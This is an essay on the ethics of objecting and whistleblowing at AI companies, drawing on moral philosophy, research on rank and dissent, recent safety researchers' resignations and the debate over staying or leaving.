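In *The Ethical Investor* (1972), John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann asked what universities should do about harm caused by companies whose shares they own. Part of their answer was the Kew Gardens principle, named after the New York neighbourhood where Kitty Genovese was murdered in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) uses trial transcripts and other legal documents to show that the available evidence does not support this story, though the principle can still be sound.

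It makes a person's duty to help depend on four things. *Need* is the seriousness of the harm, which corresponds to B. *Capability* is what someone can do without too great a sacrifice, so it combines q and c.

The ratio has no term for *proximity*, which mostly means knowing about the danger rather than being physically near it. The professor has heard about the cancelled tests, so she has a duty that an equally famous colleague who has heard nothing does not have. Dubbink (2016), in *The Bystander in Commercial Life*, uses the broader idea of being "well-placed" to help, which can also come from expertise or a relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. A doctor in a cinema audience, for example, is well-placed to help someone who has a heart attack there.

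*Last resort* means that nobody else is likely to help. This condition resembles the role-based rule, under which the professor waits for the engineer and the director. But people who wait for each other may all do nothing, so a person who can't tell whether anyone else will act should not assume that somebody will.

Peat (1973) reviewed the book in *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility* and found this part weak. He thought Simon and his co-authors relied on a metaphor where they needed an analysis, and that the principle amounted to telling people to do whatever they can if nobody else will, "no matter how futile the effort may appear". On that reading, the principle would be far more demanding than De George's test, which makes going public a duty only if it has a good enough chance of success.

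Peat's paraphrase seems too harsh, because the book limits the duty elsewhere. Mundheim, in *The University as a Shareholder and Investor in Publicly Held Corporations*, explains that the book applies a cost-benefit analysis to the university's duty, but puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the costs are too high. The same rule would suit employees. An engineer who stays silent should be able to say, at least to himself, what he would lose by speaking, though he would not have to prove that he had no duty to speak.

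### Miller's several grounds for responsibility

The political philosopher David Miller doubted that any single principle could determine who must put a bad situation right. One principle he considers in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) assigns the task according to each agent's capacity to carry it out. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, quotes Miller's objection that capacity combines effectiveness and cost, which "may not always point in the same direction". For example, the best swimmer on a beach seems the right person to rescue a drowning child, but may be recovering from heart surgery.

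Effectiveness and cost are close to q and c. Dividing q by c resolves conflicts between them, but it assumes that twice the leverage always makes up for twice the sacrifice, which is doubtful when the sacrifice is large. If the director had a 50% chance of success but would certainly lose her life, few people would consider her duty equal to that of someone with the same ratio who risked a week's pay.

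Miller's own view is pluralist. Dzah, in a thesis on Miller's 2007 book *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, lists six factors that can connect an agent to a bad situation: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, outcome responsibility, capacity, community and benefit. Outcome responsibility means that the gains and losses from an action belong to the person who took it, whether or not they deserve blame. Dzah says the six factors have equal weight and should be considered together. They don't provide a formula, and reasonable people could weigh them and disagree.

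But the list helps identify people the ratio overlooks. The manager who stopped the tests is not among the five possible objectors, because nobody expects him to object to his own decision. He is both causally and morally responsible for it, so he should be the first to put it right.

The former employee benefits if an early release raises the value of his shares, which gives him an additional reason to speak. His cost of 4 may include a fall in the value of those shares if the release is delayed, but that kind of loss is a weak excuse for silence. If it accounts for three of the four units and we exclude it, his cost drops to 1 and his ratio rises to 5, which puts him ahead of the director.

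Brooks objects in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that Miller's theory may let a state that caused suffering in another state escape responsibility for remedying it, because some other state may have stronger connections of other kinds. The same could happen here if everyone turned to the professor because she can act quickly and safely, and asked nothing more of the manager.

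But the professor's duty does not replace the manager's. She can publish her criticism this week, and the company should cover any legal bills she incurs. In *Distributing States' Duties*, Stephanie Collins (2016) also holds that duties have several sources, including causing harm and being able to help.

### Lackey on standing and the duty to object

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey comes closest to defending the combination of leverage and low risk. *The Duty to Object* (Lackey 2018) discusses the duty to correct false or harmful statements, though she thinks it also applies to actions. She argues that, unlike a duty such as keeping a promise, it varies with the objector's social status and depends on what other people do. If two people each promise to visit a friend in hospital, one visit does not release the other person. But if somebody has already corrected a false rumour effectively,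 the others in the room may have nothing left to do.

Lackey uses "status" to mean power that comes from things such as race, sex and class, as well as authority and expertise. One of her examples is a sexist remark at a university. A tenured white male professor may have a stronger duty to object than a black female junior colleague, because people are more likely to listen to him and he has much less to lose.

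To support the claim about influence, she cites a 2016 experiment by Kevin Munger, who used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke people for racist harassment. He varied the accounts' apparent race and number of followers. People rebuked by accounts that seemed to belong to white men with many followers used significantly fewer racist slurs afterwards. The experiment is reasonable evidence that status affects influence among strangers online, but an engineer who contradicts his managers is in a very different position, because they decide whether he keeps his job.

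Lackey's account differs from the ratio because, for her, an objection only has to aim at correcting the record, even if it is unlikely to persuade anyone. If the engineer has no chance of delaying the release, his q is zero and so is his ratio. He may still have a duty to write down that two weeks of tests are missing, and his note could help an investigator later.

She also points out that effective objections are a limited resource. If one colleague raises 35 objections, people start to treat her as a complainer, which would not happen if 35 colleagues raised one each. If a company's staff always left objecting to the director, her 5% would soon fall to 1%. People lower in the order should therefore take some of the cases, even when the director could do slightly better.

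Lackey compares objecting with giving to charity, where people have some choice about whom to help and when. Sometimes, though, they have to object. A cancer researcher can usually decide which bad claims to challenge, but if a colleague is about to adopt a treatment the researcher knows is harmful, the researcher has to say so immediately. Similarly, the professor may choose how much time to give to AI safety in general, but she has much less choice about whether to object to the missing tests, because she is one of the few outsiders who know about them.

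Dubbink makes a similar distinction to answer the fear that bystanders' duties would take over their lives. He argues that for overwhelmingly large problems such as global poverty, bystanders have a duty of beneficence rather than rescue, so they must respond but can still lead ordinary lives. An engineer who worries about AI as a whole can also lead an ordinary life, but that is a poor excuse for ignoring a particular test he knows is missing.

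### When other people fail to object

Lackey's view also helps with the fifty engineers who see the same alert when none of them is responsible for handling it. In her example, three colleagues hear somebody wrongly announce that their dean is resigning. If each is merely permitted to correct the mistake, nobody does wrong when all three keep quiet. But if each is required to correct it, then once one has done so, the other two fail in their duty by saying nothing, which is absurd. She concludes that the duty belongs to the group and that one member can fulfil it for everyone. When listeners resist the evidence, as they usually do with a racist belief, more people have to speak. Managers who want to beat a competitor's release may also need to hear from several engineers.

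A group duty does not determine which member should act, so the group still needs an order in which members should act, and the first person may refuse. If the director silently approves the release, the professor may have to do more than she would have if the director had objected. Philosophers call this taking up the slack.

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy denied in 1993 that people are required to do this. As Lackey explains, Murphy saw beneficence as a shared project in which each person has to sacrifice no more than would be best if everyone did their part. He was responding to the complaint that morality requires too much of people in rich countries, who might each have to give away most of their income because so few others give anything.

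In the example, suppose the professor would owe one critical article, a burden of 1, if everyone did their part. After the director fails to do their part, the professor could make up some of the lost chance by spending the summer talking to journalists and legislators, a burden of 6. On Murphy's view this would be permissible and generous, but nobody could criticise the professor for stopping after the article.

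Lackey replies with a case of two drowning children. Two people could easily save one each, but one of them stands and watches. On Murphy's view, the other person may let the second child drown after saving the first, because she has done her fair share. Some of Murphy's defenders accept this conclusion, which Lackey finds wildly counterintuitive. She also imagines two colleagues, Ben and Bill, who both face false accusations of misconduct. She suggests that having defended Ben would not excuse someone from defending Bill, even if it was another person's turn.

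Doing only a fair share can even make things worse. In another of Lackey's examples, two witnesses know that neither of two murder suspects is guilty. If one witness clears the first suspect and says nothing about the second, the police may take this silence as a sign that the second is guilty. An engineer who reports one missing test and leaves the other to a colleague may likewise lead the board to think everything else is in order.

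These replies are convincing for small extra sacrifices. The director treats the professor unfairly by leaving her to do more, but the hospital patients have done nothing unfair and would suffer if she refused. The professor has a complaint against the director, and perhaps a claim to the director's help. Murphy's view is more persuasive for large, repeated sacrifices. If colleagues fail to act every month, someone who always makes up for them will eventually have no career or private life left. The sensible limit is therefore the cost ceiling, applied to everything a person has already given up over the same problem.

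When one person fails to object, that can also change what the next person is able to do. Lackey imagines being the only one to speak about a colleague's sexual harassment. The others' silence makes the accused man look more trustworthy and exposes her to attack. Similarly, the director's approval might halve the professor's chance of success to 0.1% and double her cost to 2, which would reduce her ratio from 2 to 0.5. So powerful people who stay silent fail in their own duty and can also remove a weaker person's. But silence can also increase the next person's leverage, because the first objection may have more influence than the tenth.

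The next person in line also needs to know that those ahead of her have failed, and she should ask instead of guessing. The professor could write to the director, set a deadline before the release, and publish if the director doesn't reply by then. This takes little effort, and the director can't then say that she expected somebody else to deal with it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Each person has to estimate B, which so far has been the same number for everyone. Someone who overestimates the danger will also overestimate their duty to act. The engineer's ratio is 0.25 if he estimates the harm at 1,000, but 2.5 if he estimates it at 10,000. When anyone can act alone, the person with the most alarming estimate is the most likely to act.

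Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this matters even when everyone means well. They compare the unilateralist's curse to an auction in which bidders each estimate the value of the same object. The bidder with the highest estimate usually wins, and so may pay too much, as Armstrong (2016) also notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

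Suppose that the week of tests the company did run revealed a way for the model to break into hospital computers. Any of the engineers could publish the full results. This would warn hospitals, but it would also instruct criminals, and on balance it would do harm. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, each person's estimate equals the true value of acting plus a random error, and a person acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each engineer has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If p is that chance and N engineers judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

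1 − (1 − p)^N.

The result is 16% for one engineer, about 50% for four, 82% for ten and more than 99.9% for fifty. None of the engineers is selfish or biased, and their estimates are correct on average.

Bostrom and colleagues mention the American magazine *The Progressive*, whose staff worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s. Probably only four governments knew it then, and each had kept it secret. The staff believed that secrecy protected nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to tell whether the staff were wrong, but one group's opinion was enough to end the secrecy.

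The same problem arises in reverse when any one person can block something. Suppose a company lets each of three senior reviewers stop a training run. If a run were worth doing, with a true value of +1, and the reviewers erred independently as the engineers do, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would wrongly stop it. This is a smaller worry than mistaken publication, because the company can restart a training run but can't take back a method once criminals have learned it.

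Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways to follow it:

- People can share their evidence and reasoning before they decide.
- Each person can demand a stronger case as the number of possible actors grows. Under one set of assumptions, someone who would act alone on any estimate above zero should wait for an estimate of 0.54 when two people could act, and 1 when four could.
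- People can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to an existing institution or a majority vote. If they can't hold a vote, each can act only if they think a majority would approve.

Whistleblowing is the hardest case for this principle. Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that a wider electorate, including people outside the government, might have supported him. They also admit that people who acted alone often seem to have brought about important progress in the past, though successes may be easier to remember than failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue that people should do more on their own. Neither side has counted a fair sample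 of cases, so we can't settle the question from past examples.

A vote among AI company staff would have particular faults. Colleagues who stay silent may fear dismissal rather than disagree, and many own shares that an early release would make more valuable. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote can be skewed if it leaves out people who gave up the ability to act because they disapproved. A vote among current staff would leave out people who resigned as Saunders did. The engineer should therefore give some weight to forty-nine silent colleagues, but much less than to forty-nine who had studied the results and told him in confidence that he was wrong.

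The unilateralist's curse gives an engineer almost no reason to keep quiet inside the company. An internal objection shares evidence with people who can assess it, which is the first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose. If he is mistaken, someone can explain why, and little time is lost. In a large group, the more likely problem with internal objections is that each engineer leaves them to the others, while the danger with public disclosure is that one mistaken person acts for everybody. So the engineer should raise doubts with his manager readily but be more cautious about publishing them, because he can't take a disclosure back.

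A confidential report to a regulator lies between the two. It is a useful step for someone whose managers have ignored him, because the regulator can compare several reports and ask the company for its side before anything becomes public. If that fails too, he should consider what the public needs to know. News that the company skipped two weeks of tests would embarrass its managers but give criminals very little help, so he needs much less certainty to reveal that than to publish the method the tests uncovered.

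## Whether senior staff should go first

If the duty to object falls on people with the most leverage and the least to lose, senior staff seem the obvious people to start with. If the research director refused to approve the release, the safety engineer would not have to consider going to regulators or newspapers. The director hears from every team, so she is less likely than the engineer to overlook tests that somebody else has run, and she can probably live on her savings for longer.

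Kundro and Rothbard, in *Does Power Protect Female Moral Objectors?*, note that researchers who study organisations have also called on powerful people to object to unethical behaviour at work, assuming they will face less retaliation. But this works only if powerful people notice when something is wrong and act on it, and the evidence on whether they do is discouraging.

### Executives report less wrongdoing

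The main study of rank and dissent is Jessica Kennedy and Cameron Anderson's "Hierarchical Rank and Principled Dissent" (2017). It begins with a 1992 survey of 11,162 US federal employees. Executives' odds of reporting wrongdoing were about 64% lower than those of the lowest-ranked employees. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if half of the lowest-ranked employees reported wrongdoing, about 26% of executives would.

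This difference probably overstates how passive executives are. An executive who learns that a contractor is overcharging can cancel the contract, and then there may be nothing left to report. The difference also narrows when only reports within the organisation count, so part of it arises because junior employees are more willing to report outside. In the case of the cancelled tests, the engineer needs the director to object internally.

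A survey also can't show that rank makes people quieter, because organisations may promote people who don't complain. Kennedy and Anderson therefore ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned people high or low rank in a group, so that the high-ranking and low-ranking people otherwise differed only by chance. When participants could then object to an unethical practice in their group, those with high rank objected less.

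Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study finds that as leaders gain power, dissent against unethical behavior* (2017) quotes Kennedy's explanation that people of high rank object less because they identify more strongly with their organisation and so "fail to see unethical practices as being wrong in the first place". On this account, the director accepts the shortened tests because she believes her company is careful and a week of testing seems reasonable to her, not because she is suppressing doubts.

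The experiments are good evidence that rank itself can have this effect, but holding a rank for an experiment is very different from running a research department for ten years. A real director has had much longer to grow attached to her company, though she also knows more about the work and may have to answer for an accident. We can't tell from the experiments which difference matters more. They still give us reason to doubt that authority will make people braver. Robert Lund, for example, opposed the Challenger launch as an engineer and approved it as a manager an hour later.

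### How colleagues treat objectors of different rank

Senior people seem to be safer when they object. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?*, studied reactions to objectors with and without legitimate power, which comes from a position in a formal hierarchy. They reasoned that people expect a manager to take a stand and a junior employee to comply. A junior objector therefore seems to be disrupting the group for reasons of his own. Colleagues see him as cold, and some punish him with insults, rumours, pressure or unfriendliness.

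Three experiments tested this. In one, working people recalled a time when they had done nothing about a colleague's unethical behaviour, then described another colleague who either had or hadn't objected to it. In another, conducted online, someone refused to carry out a hiring task with racist and sexist undertones. In the third, participants joined a virtual team in a laboratory, and a team member refused to complete a business case because of concerns about child labour.

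Each time, objecting made a person seem less warm, but the effect was smaller if that person had formal power. In the online experiment, participants' intentions to punish the objector depended on how warm they found that person. In the laboratory experiment, the same was true of participants' actual behavior.

Wellman and colleagues were especially interested in observers who had gone along with the practice themselves, since someone else's objection makes them look bad. Most of the engineer's colleagues are in that position, because they kept working after the tests stopped. But the experiments measured how team members treat each other, so they are weak evidence about whether a chief executive will dismiss a director who blocks a release. The OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026 held a senior position.

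Kundro and Rothbard (2023) found that power protects women from retaliation less than it protects men. Their four studies included an analysis of existing data on 33,715 people, an experiment in which participants recalled real incidents, and two experiments whose methods and predictions were registered in advance. In an interview with Wharton, Rothbard explained that observers saw powerful women who objected as lacking self-control, meaning the ability to restrain selfish impulses for the good of the group. Warmth did not explain the result, although earlier research had suggested that people would find such women unfriendly. Women retaliated against these women as much as men did.

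One of the experiments asked people to think up ideas, using the internet if they liked, and then develop them with teammates. The researchers invented one teammate, called either Kevin or Kate and described as having either high or average power. This teammate refused to go on because copying ideas from the internet could lead to plagiarism. In one version, the teammate only called this a serious moral issue. In the other, the teammate added that it could harm the platform and the people working on it. The researchers then counted how many replies scolded or insulted the objector; one participant called their teammate "a petulant little child".

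When the objection was purely moral, only powerful men escaped the higher level of retaliation. When objectors explained the danger to the organisation, retaliation fell for both men and women. The stakes were very low, and the participants were strangers on a website with no careers to protect, so the size of the effect in an AI company is unknown. But the advice is very easy to follow. The director could tell the board that an attack on a hospital would hurt patients and also bring lawsuits and new regulation. She should not rely on the argument about lawsuits and regulation alone, because the release may well be profitable, and a board that has heard only about the company's interests will then have no reason to stop.

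These results also affect the order in which people should object. If the director in the invented example would face more retaliation than a man, raising her cost from 20 units to 26, her ratio of benefit to cost would fall from 2.5 to about 1.9. The professor, whose ratio is 2, would then go before her. Expecting less of women would be an odd response. A male colleague of the same rank can instead object alongside her, which spreads the retaliation and makes it harder for others to dismiss her as impulsive.

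### When loyalty rather than fear keeps people quiet

Senior people apparently suffer less for objecting but still object less often. If Kennedy and Anderson are right about the cause, legal funds, job offers and anonymous channels will help engineers much more than directors, because directors' silence doesn't come from fear. Something has to make directors look at the decision as an outsider would.

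One way is to decide early. Before the three weeks of tests began or any competitor had announced anything, the director could have written down which missing results would make her refuse approval. To approve without them, she would then have to explain why she had changed her mind, which is harder than deciding that one week is probably enough. OpenAI's dissent reports could help in a similar way when senior people already find the case for going ahead convincing.

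Senior staff should take the lead in refusing a release, and bear the risk of doing so, but they should be among the last to give an opinion on whether it is safe. Once a senior person has told a meeting that the tests look sufficient, an engineer who has found a gap in them can report it only by contradicting her.

Junior staff can't treat the director's stronger duty to object as a reason to wait for her, because the people with the strongest duty may be the last to notice the problem.

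### Jacob Coxon's resignation

AI companies look like an exception to this research, because many of their leaders say openly that the technology could be catastrophic. Coxon's resignation tested how far that openness goes. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He was not senior. He joined Anthropic at 27, without a doctorate (Antonin, 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*).

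An Anthropic researcher announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in a post on X, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood it well but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to do it as responsibly.

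Coxon gave up a good deal, though less than some accounts suggest. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and its shares begin to vest after six. Axios reported that he still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but warned that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. He disclosed no particular wrongdoing, so his post was a protest against a course of action rather than whistleblowing.

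Two more senior colleagues then backed part of what Coxon had said while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was right that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

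If Marks is right, senior staff at AI companies do not share the blindness that Kennedy and Anderson describe. But his remark is one insider's impression, and worrying about a technology is different from objecting to what one's own company does with it. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger, but he wrote that he believed "Anthropic is trying its best", not that it was acting irresponsibly. This might reflect strong identification with the company. A loyal employee can admit that the whole industry is dangerous and still think their own employer ought to be in front, though they may also be right about their employer.

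The executives who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July had also asked for a slowdown, but they did so as a group and kept their jobs, while a researcher who had been at the company for four months resigned.

Money, like loyalty, can discourage senior staff from objecting. Nolan reported in September that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A senior employee with a large holding has a strong reason to avoid a scandal before such a sale. Once she can sell some of her shares, she can no longer use the excuse that her wealth exists only on paper.

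### Earlier departures

Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people more senior than Coxon had already left AI companies with similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk. Ilya Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 amid disputes over how much priority safety should have, and Jan Leike resigned the same month. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

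| Person | Position | Date of resignation | Views of the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Member of Anthropic's safeguards team | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 115 million |

On these figures, rank did not determine who got attention. Coxon's post had about 19 times as many views as Leike's. Politicians from both American parties responded to Coxon within roughly two days, including Senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell".

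Lichtenberg suggests that timing explains much of the difference. By September most Americans opposed new data centers near their homes, so they were ready to hear bad news about AI. He also describes the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma. Support from Hubinger and Marks may also have helped, because it made Coxon harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee. There are too few cases to separate these causes.

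An employee considering resigning should therefore not expect Coxon's result. Most public resignations reach far fewer people, and the rare one that reaches as many may do so because of events the employee couldn't foresee.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterwards, by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's criticism carries particular weight because he was in charge of describing the company's tests to the public, and so was well placed to know how it conducts them. But an outsider can learn very little about what went wrong from the word "broken". A list of the tests or decisions that troubled him would be more useful, though confidentiality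 rules might stop him from publishing one.

### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, addressed an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. In the letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that an American company has to win the race against China or another American company, because he thinks none of them is ready to build such AI systems safely.

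Much of the letter is about self-deception. Bengio writes that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the dangers were remote and that somebody else would fix them. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. Bengio is describing loyalty to one's own research. In someone who has spent ten years building a company's models, this and the group loyalty that Kennedy and Anderson studied probably reinforce each other.

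Bengio also has a stake in the matter, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and the letter asks for "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. His stake doesn't make his argument wrong, and an organisation that hires people who leave reduces what they lose by leaving. His critics start from his concession that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

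### Who would take the job instead

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, makes a simple case for staying. Plenty of talented engineers want to work at AI companies, so a company will replace anyone who resigns from an alignment job with someone equally skilled who doesn't care whether AI destroys humanity. It will go on at the same speed with less conscientious staff. Insiders can also influence decisions, and if they eventually resign, especially together, people will take more notice than if they had never joined.

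People who use this argument to justify staying also have to act on their concern. If the replacement would do the job equally well, the two employees differ only in what their concern leads them to do. The worried one might choose research that could work on much more powerful models, or object when her managers cancel a test. If she does neither, the company gets the same work from her as it would have from the replacement she fears.

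Suppose a safety researcher is deciding whether to resign publicly. If she stays, she has a 3% chance each year of getting a dangerous decision reversed, while her replacement would have a 1% chance, so staying adds about two percentage points a year. If resigning had a 5% chance of getting such a decision reversed, it would be better than staying for two years but worse than staying for three. People therefore have more reason to leave now if they expect the dangerous period to be short, and more reason to wait if they think they could resign later with the same effect.

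The argument that a company can easily replace anyone who leaves is also less convincing for senior technical staff than for anyone else. A company that offers a handful of researchers enormous bonuses evidently doesn't believe it could easily find others as good. If one of them stopped improving its models, the company might slow down, so senior staff who build models have more reason to leave. Those who can stop a release, such as a director with a veto, have more reason to stay, because the chief executive may choose a successor who will approve releases more readily.

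A senior employee who resigns is sometimes not replaced. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team within days of Leike's resignation. Those who favour staying can argue that the company lost the team because its leaders left, while those who favour leaving can reply that a company willing to dissolve the team so quickly had not been giving it much influence.

### Safety-minded companies in the race

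A broader version of the dispute concerns whole companies. In *Against SURA*, the essayist Alexander (2026) argues against "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that safety-minded companies should stop development regardless of what their rivals do, and that their safety-minded employees should quit. He too would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he wants a backup, Plan C, in case governments never agree to one. Under Plan C, companies that take alignment seriously would build up a lead of, say, six months, pause together just before superintelligence, and use that time for alignment research with the help of very advanced models.

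Plan C needs good alignment teams inside the leading companies, so on this view a resignation weakens teams that humanity may need later. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and admits that the companies would have to get many subtle points right, but he objects to sacrificing it for a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue, and should ideally tell others to stop too. He also thinks quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's case supports him if "works" means attracting attention, but it isn't yet clear that the attention changed what either company did.

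In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) judges Plan C by a rule he learned from Alexander's earlier writing, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. He thinks Plan C fails this test. Under the plan, a company reasons that powerful AI is dangerous, that it is one of the good companies, and that it should therefore speed up. Every company can believe this about itself, and if they all act on it, they create the race that each gives as its reason for racing. The same problem arises when an employee stays because the replacement would be worse, if staff at every rival reason the same way.

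This is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle what one person should do. If the race will continue regardless, an alignment researcher who quits on principle follows a rule that others ignore, and the models may be less safe as a result. The rule applies most strongly to people whose work makes the models more powerful, because they add to the race directly. Coxon worked on pretraining and believed that his company was gambling with people's lives, so his work was much harder to justify than Hubinger's is.

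The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October gave another reason for staying, which is that safety staff see risks before anyone else. But seeing a risk early helps others only if the person who sees it is allowed to tell someone or willing to do so without permission.

Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because if they and their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He tried to escape that choice by moving to an outside evaluator. He had left Anthropic about two weeks before his post of 11 September and was about to join METR. He doubts that governments will restrain the companies while nobody outside can see what the most advanced models are doing. An evaluator can give the public some of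 that information without building the models, but only to the extent that the companies give it access.

Hubinger and Marks spoke publicly and kept their jobs, which senior staff should consider doing before they consider resigning. Staying preserves their access and any power they have to stop a release, and speaking publicly makes it safer for junior colleagues to say the same. Their statements have to include objections to particular decisions by their own company to count as more than a general warning. If those objections fail repeatedly, the case for leaving becomes much stronger.

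### Evidence that would decide between leaving and staying

Both sides rely heavily on guesses that somebody could check against data. The claim about replacements is the easiest to check. For each safety researcher who has left a leading company since 2023, one could find out how long the post stayed empty, who filled it, and what that person had said about catastrophic risk before being hired. If the successors were about as concerned as the people they replaced, the main argument for staying would be much weaker. If companies left the posts empty or gave them to people with no interest in the danger, Bengio's advice would seem to have a serious downside.

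Measuring how much influence insiders have would require AI companies to record internal objections, including the objector's rank, the request and what happened next. An outside evaluator could then judge how often an objection changed a decision that managers would otherwise have gone ahead with. Saunders got OpenAI to promise restraint over its most dangerous models, which shows that objections sometimes change decisions, but he chose that example himself, and nobody has published how often colleagues like him failed. The record would also show whether executives object less than their staff or just fix more problems without writing anything down.

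Judging the effect of public resignations requires comparing what companies and governments did afterwards with what they had already planned to do. A senator's speech is weak evidence of an effect. A delayed release, or a new legal duty whose sponsors say a resignation persuaded them, would be much stronger. Counting every resignation, including those that attracted no attention, would also be important.

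Self-deception is the hardest to measure, but there is a fairly simple test. Halberstadt advises people to set their red lines publicly before they take a job. Senior staff who have already joined could do so now, or leave a sealed list with a lawyer. After a few years, someone could open the lists and count how many red lines had been crossed and how many people had stayed anyway. An employee who stayed might have a good explanation, such as a new safeguard that nobody had foreseen. But if nearly everyone had stayed and had an explanation, it would be hard to keep believing that senior staff stay in order to object when the time comes.

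## Researchers with secure funding or private means

The professor in the example doesn't need a legal fund or a sealed list of red lines, because the company can't dismiss her, end her visa or keep her shares if she publishes an article about the cancelled tests. She came second to the research director in the invented ranking by expected benefit over cost, even though her chance of changing the decision was just 0.2%.

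A tenured professor can lose research contracts, access to models and friends in industry, but she will almost certainly keep her salary. A colleague on a three-year grant is less safe, because he will soon have to apply for another. Journalists and legislators tend to believe academics, who also have time to work out an argument carefully. But academics usually don't know what happened inside the company.

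Staff at independent evaluation organizations and non-profits are paid from donations and grants. Some of them see unreleased models and internal documents, and a company that has given them this access will find it awkward to ignore their report. But the company can refuse them access next time, so an evaluator who speaks out puts her colleagues' work at risk as well as her own.

Former employees who live on vested shares often know the most. Those who left recently can describe who decides on a release and what usually persuades those people. By objecting, they risk losing friends, being sued for breach of confidentiality, and seeing their remaining shares fall in value. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly when companies release a new model every few months. But they have money and can use it to pay other people's legal fees.

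### Three protests in the Manhattan Project

AI researchers often compare themselves with the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Saunders wrote that he would like to think he would have resigned as Joseph Rotblat did, or signed Leo Szilard's petition. These physicists were insiders on a secret military project, but the best known of them had reputations that would get them work elsewhere, and this helped them when they protested.

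Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In March 1944 he heard General Groves say over dinner that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project and asked to leave.

Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could easily show that the agents had invented conversations, but he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and a box of his research notes and letters vanished on the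 way.

His colleagues therefore never heard the argument that might have led some of them to follow him. He later gathered that most had no moral scruples about the work. Those who had scruples stayed most often because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some expected it to save American lives, and others feared for their careers.

Rotblat published the story only in 1985, and it may oversimplify why he left. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the biographer Andrew Brown's view that the British in effect pushed Rotblat out. Groves worried that foreign scientists would carry secrets home, so it suited the head of the British mission to remove members who were not British. Rotblat may have both wanted to leave and been unwelcome. In either case, he left without objecting publicly, and the work continued.

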